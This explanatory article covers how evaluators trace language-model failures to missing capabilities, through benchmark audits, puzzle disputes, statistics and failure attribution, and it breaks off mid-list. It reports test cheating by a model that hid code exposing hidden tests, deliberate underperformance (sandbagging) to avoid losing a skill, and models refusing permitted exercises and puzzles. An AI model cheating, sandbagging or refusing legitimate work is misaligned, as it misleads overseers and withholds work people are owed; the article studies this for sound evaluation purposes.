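# Tracing a model's failure to a missing capability and building a test for it

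## What it means to trace a failure to a missing capability

To trace a failure to a missing capability, an AI evaluator asks why a model failed a task, identifies a more general ability the model may lack, and builds a test for that ability rather than for the original task. Psychologists have long worked this way with infants and animals. AI evaluators were slower to adopt the practice because most AI systems were built for a single task, and it was enough to measure how well they did it.

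The systems in question are mostly language models: programs that have learned from very large bodies of text to predict what text comes next, and that people use to answer questions, write software and do office work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks together with a rule for marking the answers, and a score is a summary of the marks. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual kind of score as an average:

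$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

Here π is the system, M is the set of tasks, R(π, μ) is the system's expected mark on task μ, and p(μ) is the weight of that task. The mark is an expected value because the same model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. The formula gives no information about why the system got those marks, or about any task outside M.

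A capability is a lasting property of a system that explains its success or failure across many different tasks. Hernández-Orallo, who uses the word "ability", adds that a task can require an ability without that ability being enough for the task. Driving a car, for example, requires spatial ability and much else. This is the main reason it is hard to trace a failure to a missing capability. A system without spatial ability will drive badly, but a system that drives badly may have good spatial ability and not know the traffic rules.

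*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a definition that evaluators can apply directly. A model has a capability if its average result, across a range of questions and phrasings, is well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training.

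### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long described the gap between a score and a capability using Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when asked to show that knowledge. For example, an English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim", while one who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that research comparing people with machines had neglected this distinction, especially when interpreting machines' failures.

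Two of Firestone's examples show how to test whether a failure comes from a missing capability. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for gravity, which could be because they don't understand it or because they control their hands poorly. So psychologists devised a test that needs no hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, which suggests they do know something about gravity. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which strengthened the evidence for a missing capability.

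In both cases the researchers removed a suspected obstacle and checked whether the failure remained. Firestone turns this into three rules for comparing people with machines: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Some machine failures remain after such changes. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on simple abstract figures. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People and networks chose from the same two answers, so restricted answers could not explain the difference.

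*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists obstacles that can make a language model fail despite having the capability being tested, including the format of the prompt, the way the software cuts text into units, the length of the input and the limits on the output. It gives the example of a model without instruction training that cannot answer a psychological test in the required form, but may still assign the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out that a student can succeed without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of anxiety. They observe that researchers who study language models apply this distinction between performance and competence almost exclusively to successes. Anyone who wants to infer a missing capability from a failure needs to apply it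 to failures too.

### An invented example: the ledger

Suppose a company gives a language model a ledger of 300 lines and asks for the total, without letting it run code or write out its working. The model gets the total wrong. The company then tries 100 ledgers of that length, and the model fails on 60. Adding up ledgers is the surface task, meaning the task where the failure first appeared.

At least four explanations fit. The model may misread some of the entries. It may read them correctly but make an arithmetic error. It may add any two numbers correctly but lose track of the running total. Or it may reach the right total but write it with a comma, which the marking program rejects.

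The ledgers alone cannot separate these explanations, but other tasks can. The evaluator asks the model to copy out the amounts without adding them. She gives it 1,000 separate pairs of numbers to add, of the sizes that occur in the ledgers. She describes five cups, one with a coin under it, then writes a long series of sentences that each swap two cups, and asks where the coin is. Finally she asks for the totals of ledgers with only three lines. She marks the first three tasks by hand, so that format cannot matter there, and leaves the short ledgers to the original marking program. If a single cause accounts for all the failures, the explanations predict these results:

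| Explanation | Copying the amounts from 100 ledgers | Adding 1,000 pairs | Following the coin | Totalling three lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads entries | An error in about 60 copies | Right | Right | Nearly always right |
| Slips in arithmetic | Right | About 3 errors | Right | Nearly always right |
| Loses the running total | Right | Right | Worse as the swaps mount up | Right |
| Writes the total in a rejected form | Right | Right | Right | Wrong as often as before |

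The figure of three errors comes from a short calculation. A ledger of 300 amounts takes 299 additions. If the model gets each one right with probability q, and its errors are independent and never cancel out, it gets the whole ledger right with probability q²⁹⁹. Setting that equal to 0.4 gives a q of about 0.997, or three errors in a thousand additions. A test of twenty additions would almost certainly miss an error rate that low, and an evaluator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model's arithmetic was sound. With 1,000 additions, the chance of seeing no errors is about 5%.

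The cup test must be written with the same care. If each sentence stated the coin's current location, the model could answer from the last sentence alone. That would be a shortcut, a way to score well on a test without the capability it is meant to measure.

Suppose the model fails only with the cups. The evaluator can then hypothesize that it cannot keep a value up to date through a long series of changes. This capability isn't specific to money or addition, so the model should also have trouble with stock records and long chess games described in words. It should make fewer errors on the ledger if it may write down a subtotal after every line. If it does, the evaluator can claim only that the capability is missing under the conditions of the test. In real failures, two of the four causes may well operate together.

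*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern in a simulated world. A software agent fails to find a reward hidden behind a wall. It may lack object permanence (the understanding that hidden things still exist), memory, or skill in moving around. One failure isn't enough to determine which. If the agent does well on other tasks that require memory or complex navigation, a lack of object permanence becomes the likely cause, and the evaluator can predict that the agent will fail a new task that relies heavily on it.

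### The order of the work

The ledger example skipped some steps. In full, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Confirm the failure. The evaluator repeats the attempt and checks the question, the answer key and the harness, the software that passes inputs to the model and collects its answers. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because unstable output, ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer can each produce one.
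2. Locate it. Somewhere in the transcript, the full record of the attempt, a first step went wrong, and later errors may only be its consequences.
3. Form explanations and test them. An explanation is of use only if it predicts a result that its rivals do not. One method is to hand the model the correct result of an earlier step and see whether the later step still fails.
4. Name the capability, as broadly as the evidence allows and no more broadly.
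5. Build a targeted test, an evaluation that measures this one capability while asking for as little else as possible.
6. Check the test, since it may measure something other than its name suggests.
7. Reinterpret it when models pass. They may have gained the capability or found a shortcut, and if they still fail the surface task, they lack something else as well.

The company could instead write more ledgers to measure the failure rate more precisely, but it still would not know why the model fails. Going from 100 ledgers to 10,000 narrows the uncertainty on that rate from about ten percentage points either way to about one.

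It also gives little basis for predicting results on other work. Capability tests can help, though the evidence is mixed. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) reports an exploratory experiment with models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Results on tests of eight capabilities helped to predict the models' accuracy on texts from new domains, especially distant ones, but some models that did better on a capability generalised worse. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 2,664 tasks by which of 18 models passed and failed them, and used the groups to predict failures. The prediction reached an AUC of 0.88, meaning that a randomly chosen failure ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen success 88% of the time. This is good evidence that failures come in patterns, but weaker evidence that any particular name for a pattern is right. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which rates tasks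 and models on 18 named abilities, predicts results on new tasks with about 88% accuracy.

Knowing the cause of a failure also helps developers choose training data. If a model makes mistakes in ledgers because it misreads columns, more arithmetic practice will do little to help. A developer who knows only the failure rate can't tell whether to train the model on reading columns or on arithmetic.

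Testing capabilities separately can also give early warning of improvement. Suppose a task needs four capabilities, each of which works half the time, independently of the others. The model succeeds on about 6% of attempts. If each capability improves to 80%, it succeeds on about 41%. Tests of the four capabilities show this improvement as it happens, while an evaluator who watches only the whole task sees almost none of it until late.

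### The main doubt

A model may have no single property that matches the capability's name. "Keeping a value up to date" sounds like one capability because in people it more or less is. A language model might handle problems about cups and problems about ledgers through unrelated processes learned from different parts of the training text.

Hernández-Orallo describes a program that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003. It had fewer than 1,000 lines, took twelve IQ tests and averaged about 96, within the normal human range. It recognised kinds of question that Sanghi and Dowe had seen beforehand and switched to a routine for each. Although IQ tests predict a good deal about people, they predicted nothing about this program, which could only answer IQ questions.

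How much the doubt matters depends on what one requires of a capability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes the psychometrician Borsboom's account, on which a test measures a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The paper finds this too demanding for language models and argues that talk of capabilities can be justified by helping people describe and predict what a model does, whether or not some matching part exists inside it. That standard seems right for most practical work, but a proposed capability does not yet meet it if it has only explained the failures that suggested it.

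Even a successful prediction can mislead when it is tested on models of different sizes. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so scores on two tests can rise and fall together even if the tests require no specific capability in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that two common statistical methods for extracting capabilities from benchmark scores treat a model's scale as a capability. If small models failed both the cups and the ledgers while large ones passed both, that would only weakly support the diagnosis.

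### Origins

In a 2014 lecture, Hernández-Orallo said that specialised systems call for task-oriented evaluation, while general systems, which must cope with tasks they have never seen, call for ability-oriented evaluation. He judged ability-oriented evaluation to be at a very early stage. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) published the bAbI tasks, twenty sets of simple questions about a simulated world, each meant to check one skill. They complained that existing reading tests mixed so many skills that nobody could tell what a failing system lacked. Their own tasks led them to fix a system called a Memory Network, which scored 20% on questions that required three facts and 27% on a simple induction task because it always looked up exactly two facts. When they let it look up as many as it needed, it scored 100% on both. They had trained the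 system on each task separately, so a failure reflected what it could learn from 1,000 examples, and they warned that passing all twenty tasks would not bring a system close to full reasoning.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues applied the approach to finished models with CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. The tester makes a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as negation or the order of events, and whose columns are kinds of test, then fills in the cells with many simple examples. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, had scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the sentences containing negation in a standard benchmark of film reviews. On sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74% of the time and RoBERTa 30%. The team also gave 18 practitioners two hours to find faults in a model. Those who worked unaided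 found an average of 2.2 serious faults each, those who received a short list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had software for generating examples found 6.2. Each group had only six people, so the figures are rough, but most of the gain came from the list.

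## Ruling out failures that say nothing about capability

Before asking which capability a model lacks, an evaluator has to check that the model caused the failure. The task may have no correct solution, or the marking program may reject correct solutions. Such faults cause a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose one task in ten is broken, so that no model can pass it. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 55 tasks in every 100, including the 10 broken ones. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails only 14 or 15, and the same 10 make up more than two-thirds of its failures. Broken tasks are therefore most concentrated among the few that the best models still fail.

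### Broken tasks and answer keys

OpenAI ran into this problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a bug report or feature request along with the unfixed code, then writes a change. The changed code must pass tests that the model never sees. OpenAI had already screened the problems in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates and the faulty ones were thrown out, leaving these 500.

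By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the models or the problems were responsible. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the description left open, and in another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

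One problem asks the model to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another problem, the original programmers fixed three separate faults at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

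The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 often failed, so it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A score of 80.9% leaves about 95 failures, and faults in the benchmark could account for most of them. The 82 can't simply be subtracted from the 95, though, because models pass some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

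OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, then withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A separate audit of the whole set, reported in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

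The lower figure makes sense, because a model can still pass some broken tasks. Some of the tests in SWE-bench Pro check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best model scored 80.3%, so it failed about 144 tasks. If 30% of the tasks (about 219) are broken, the model must have passed at least 75 of the broken ones. An evaluator with a single failed task can do the same audit on a small scale by reading the description without the tests, deciding what would count as a correct answer, and only then checking whether the tests accept it.

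### Scoring rules

A sound task can still mislead if the marking rule gives the same zero to very different behaviour. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, encountered an extreme case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It uses more than 100 coding tasks, which, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, take people from a few minutes to a day.

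GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR marked those attempts:

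| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

These rules suit different questions. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as asked, which is what a customer wants to know. It is a poor basis for saying what the model cannot do, since a model that cheated might have been able to work out the answer. Leaving those attempts out seems right for a question about capability, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator who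 sees such a failure can close the loophole, state the rule more plainly and run the task again.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 a team at Apple drew a much larger conclusion from failures. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size the team could increase step by step:

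- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg is free for use. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line must change places, using one empty space. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
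- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and produce. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. In the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, giving the models the solution algorithm made no real difference. The paper concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving capabilities and might be close to fundamental barriers.

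Lawsen (2025) raised the most damaging objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointing out that the models had scored zero on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. The team had used a three-person boat even for six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible.

Lawsen also objects to the length of the required answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full solution with 12 disks but not with 13. He acknowledges that most models had already collapsed before nine disks, which weakens the objection. He argues instead that the models chose to stop early, and quotes one that stopped listing moves to keep its answer from getting too long. When he asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

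Claude Opus, a language model, wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus used this against those who had cited the comment. But the point about River Crossing doesn't depend on Lawsen, since mathematicians had already proved it.

In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Lawrence Chan (2025) reran part of the experiment and read the answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working it out. A later model, Claude Opus 4, often refused outright in its chat app and called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone". This would explain why the models wrote less working on the larger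 puzzles. It also shows why evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The Apple team responded in a revised version, dropping River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion because the models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, well within the token limit, and made their first wrong move early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. They also rejected the request for a program because they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself.

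The early mistakes rule out the token limit as the cause. They are consistent with what Chan saw, because a model that writes a list of moves without working it out will also go wrong early. But Chan saw this only with nine or more disks, so the failures with seven and eight disks still need another explanation.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten attempts at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable cases, and this time the model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves.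 It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little difficulty with any of the puzzles that used a two-person boat. After removing the impossible cases, the Apple team had relied on such a puzzle, with three pairs and an 11-move solution, to argue that River Crossing still showed a limit of reasoning models. The limit seems to have been specific to the models the team tested.

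All that is left of the original claim is that several models from 2025 could not reliably write out the 255 moves for eight disks by hand. That is a real failure and worth diagnosing, but an inability to reason is only one possible explanation. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute failures on long repetitive tasks to small errors that build up until one changes the output. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the Apple design to nine families of puzzles, points to a limited capacity to track the puzzle's state.

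### Format, harness and elicitation

Psychologists who study children use the term "task demands" for whatever a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea to AI. An evaluator can test whether a model knows which of two sentences is grammatical by asking it or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. Asking adds a demand, because the model must also understand the question and answer in the right form. Models did worse under the more demanding methods on grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning, and the gap was widest for small models with little training. Today's leading models are far larger and should have less trouble with the form of a question, but long tasks add other demands.

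One such demand in the Tower of Hanoi is remembering where all the disks are. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They first confirmed the collapse with up to eight disks, in runs where no answer hit the token limit. Then they let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models did worse than before and often went in loops.

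This is evidence against the idea that the models failed only because they lost track of the disks, but it is not conclusive, because using the tool added other difficulties. A model that could previously write the whole solution at once, perhaps partly from memory, now had to make up to 255 separate decisions while its record of past moves grew longer. When a simplified format lowers the score, the evaluator should suspect that it has made something else harder.

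Failures can also come from the harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes running every model in the same plain harness, with a command line and no special tools. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a model may do better with tools that suit it. The first large runs also exposed faults in the evaluation framework, which CAIS helped to fix. If nobody had noticed these faults, the failures they caused could have been counted against the models.

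Elicitation, the prompting, settings and budget that an evaluator uses to get a model to show what it can do, can also change where the model's limit appears to be. The Apple team tested DeepSeek-R1 on Blocks World at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always choose its most probable next token, and it collapsed at four blocks. With ordinary sampling, which chooses tokens partly at random, it did not collapse until 30. The test showed, as the team intended, that random slips had not caused the collapse. But an evaluator who had used only temperature zero would have put the limit at four blocks.

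A model may also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. In 2024, Apollo Research reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill.

### How many failures support "cannot"

Once the evaluator has dealt with these causes, the number of attempts still limits what she can claim. Let p be the model's true chance of success on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long run of failures unlikely, so the evaluator can rule out any value of p that would make the result she saw less than 5% likely. The highest value she cannot rule out satisfies

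$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. For ten failures in a row it is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts will fail ten times running about once in 18 such trials. For more than about 20 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation. The experiments above made very different numbers of attempts, and the last column shows the bound that applies if every attempt at a given setting fails:

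| Experiment | Attempts at each setting | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, Tower of Hanoi | 1 | 95% |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Tower of Hanoi | 10 | 26% |
| Shojaee and colleagues, all four puzzles | 25 | 11% |
| OpenAI, o3 on SWE-bench Verified | 64 | 4.6% |
| For comparison | 100 | 3.0% |

A single failed run is therefore almost no evidence about one model on one puzzle. To bring the bound below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 runs that all fail. The evidence for a collapse at around eight disks is stronger than any single row of the table, because different teams saw it in different models.

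All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. At temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so 100 attempts provide little more evidence than one. Attempts can also share a fault. If the marking program rejects every total with a comma in it, as in the ledger example, 100 failures are certain however well the model adds. Using different tasks avoids some of the repetition but changes what the bound describes. If a model fails on 100 different ledgers, one attempt each, its average success rate over those ledgers is probably below 3%. For any particular ledger, the evaluator has still seen only one attempt, so the upper bound on the model's success rate there is 95%.

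## Reading failures and forming explanations

Once an evaluator has ruled out broken tasks, faulty marking and a poor setup, the remaining failures are real, but she doesn't yet know what caused them. She looks for the causes in the transcripts. For an agent, meaning a model that uses tools and acts over many steps, one transcript can run to hundreds of messages.

### How to read a transcript

The investigator should read successes as well as failures. If a model repeats itself in 80% of its failed attempts, that isn't evidence that repetition causes failure if it also repeats itself in 80% of its successful ones. The most useful comparison is between a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. She should also choose transcripts at random, because people tend to remember the strange ones. If 50 randomly chosen failures contain no refusals, the formula for runs of failures gives an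 upper bound of about 6% on the share of all failures that contain one.

In each failed transcript, she marks the first error that decided the outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, make this precise. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit. The decisive step is then

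$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule and look for the point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later another agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Zhang's rule picks the invention. Chen's picks the missed check, because until then the system could still have recovered. An evaluator who follows the first rule will want to test factual recall, and one who follows the second will want to test checking, so readers need to agree on a rule before they start.

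The evaluator then writes a free note on each failure in plain words, without a list of categories in front of her, since readers given a list tend to find what is on it. After a few dozen transcripts she groups the notes that describe the same thing and defines each group strictly enough for someone else to apply. A second reader labels the same transcripts without seeing her labels. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

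$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the share of cases on which the readers disagree, and D_e is the share on which they would disagree if they assigned the same labels at random. Suppose two readers sort 100 failures into three groups, each placing 70, 20 and 10 cases in the groups, and they disagree on 20 cases. Random labels in those proportions would disagree about 46% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.46, or about 0.57. Alpha is lower than the raw agreement of 80% because two readers who both favour the largest group will often agree by luck.

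Experts find it hard to identify what caused a failure. Chen's annotators had an agreement (alpha) of 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step. Zhang's three annotators spent 84 hours on 184 failures, almost half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

### Nine models on 71 security exercises

The UK AI Security Institute studied a much larger set of transcripts from agents attempting cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the agent must find a hidden piece of text called a flag, for example by breaking into a service on another machine. Nine models from two developers made ten attempts at each of 71 exercises, producing 6,390 transcripts. The Institute calls the models A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, numbered from oldest to newest. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the text a model can take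 in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens.

Staff first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten exercises. They then used software to measure what they had noticed, counting messages, tool calls and certain phrases. For some transcripts, they used another model, GPT-4.1, to check whether each message contained a particular statement, such as that the task could not be solved.

The most serious discovery was that B4 often refused to do the exercises. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The pass rate counted these attempts as failures to solve the exercise, even though B4 had not tried. The Institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the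 exercises.

Other models gave up more gradually. On ten exercises that no model solved, B1, B2 and B3 spent 20% to 60% of their messages declaring the task impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. A1 wrote long letters of resignation, one of which began "My dearest friend". A4 kept switching between approaches, B1 got stuck repeating the same tool calls, and B2 and B3 grew wordier and less coherent as their transcripts got longer.

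The study also shows why one search method isn't enough. GPT-4.1 found almost no refusals in the messages it read from B5, but a keyword search found a refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. GPT-4.1 had read only some of the exercises, and its results were percentages of messages, so a single refusal among several hundred messages would barely have changed them.

This evidence does not establish what caused the failures. In A1, B2 and B3, long messages coincided with fewer tool calls. The models may have failed because they stopped making attempts, or they may have stopped because they were already stuck, in which case encouraging them to continue would have helped little. The Institute left that question for future work and did not test which problems a different prompt would have fixed.

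### Automated attribution

At half an hour each, reading all 6,390 transcripts would take about 3,000 hours. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the decisive step. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by teams of agents that share a task. Of these, 126 come from teams assembled by software and 58 from a single hand-designed system. GPT-4o read each log all at once, step by step until it flagged a mistake, or by repeatedly narrowing the log to the half it judged to contain the error.

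Reading the whole log worked best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading it step by step worked best for naming the exact step, but accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for picking a step at random. On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

The task was hard partly because the Who&When logs record what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with complete records, and their main method found the right step in 30.3% of them. Letting the method re-run the system from a suspected step raised accuracy to 33.3%, while hiding the inputs and the system description lowered it to 17%. Newer systems also do better on Who&When itself. *FALAT* (2026), which searches a transcript by tracing the dependencies between steps, reports 46% accuracy on the automatically assembled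 teams and 29% on the hand-built system.

These percentages mean little without a baseline, as Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, demonstrate. They tried rules that never read the transcript, such as always naming the last step, and propose that researchers report a method's lift:

$$L = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}$$

Acc(f) is the accuracy of method f, and A_pos is the accuracy of the best rule that uses position alone. The comparison for Who&When looks like this:

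| How the step is chosen | Assembled teams (126 failures) | Hand-built system (58 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 19% | 4% |
| Best rule using position alone | 16% (always the first) | 12% (always the last) |
| Best method in Zhang and colleagues | 26% | 9% |
| *FALAT* | 46% | 29% |
| Best published results in Naagarajan and Streif | 52% | 28% |

On the hand-built system, GPT-4o did worse in 2025 than a rule of always blaming the last step. The newer systems have real skill, but they still miss the right step about half the time or more.

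Naagarajan and Streif also found that many failures have no decisive step. In three sets of failures by agents serving airline and retail customers, always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up while the goal was still within reach, and by convention the labels marked the step where they gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures, only 66 (11%) contained an action that put the goal out of reach. Other transcripts contain too many errors to single one out. In the TRAIL collection, 81% of transcripts have more than one error. A reader looking for the decisive step therefore needs to be able to answer "none" or "several". In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators marked every step that contributed to a failure, so they didn't have to choose just one.

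Researchers can get more reliable labels by causing failures deliberately. To build Who&When Pro, researchers planted one error in each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), methods already score almost perfectly on the single-agent runs. But a planted mistake in an otherwise sound run is probably easier to spot than the cause of a natural failure.

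Total counts may be more useful than individual verdicts for diagnosing a missing capability. All three of Zhang's methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system was most often at fault, even though they misjudged many single cases. But the totals are reliable only if the errors roughly cancel out. The GPT-4o judge in Naagarajan and Streif's tests tended to blame early steps, and a bias like that would make faulty planning look more common than it is. An evaluator can check for this bias by labelling a random sample of failures herself.

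### Grouping failures across whole benchmarks

On benchmarks of short questions, evaluators can look for kinds of question a model tends to get wrong without reading the transcripts. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models*, took this approach with about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks. They had GPT-4o solve each question step by step and name the skill each step used, at several levels of detail. For example, one step in a music question was labeled as perception, visual recognition, symbol identification and treble clef recognition. They then grouped questions that shared a skill into a "skill-slice", merged slices with nearly identical names, and ended up with 332 slices of at least 100 questions each. Other models judged 94.1% of the listed skills relevant to their questions.

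Three leading models of the time scored within 0.4% of each other overall, but their scores on slices differed widely. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. The differences also held on new questions. When the team sent each question to whichever model had done best on the relevant skills elsewhere, accuracy rose by about 3%.

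A year later, *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranged capabilities in a tree, so that an evaluator does not have to choose the level of detail in advance. The software builds the tree in four stages.

1. A language model writes a short description of the capability that each question requires.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
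3. A clustering program splits the questions into groups with similar descriptions, then splits each group again, down to single questions.
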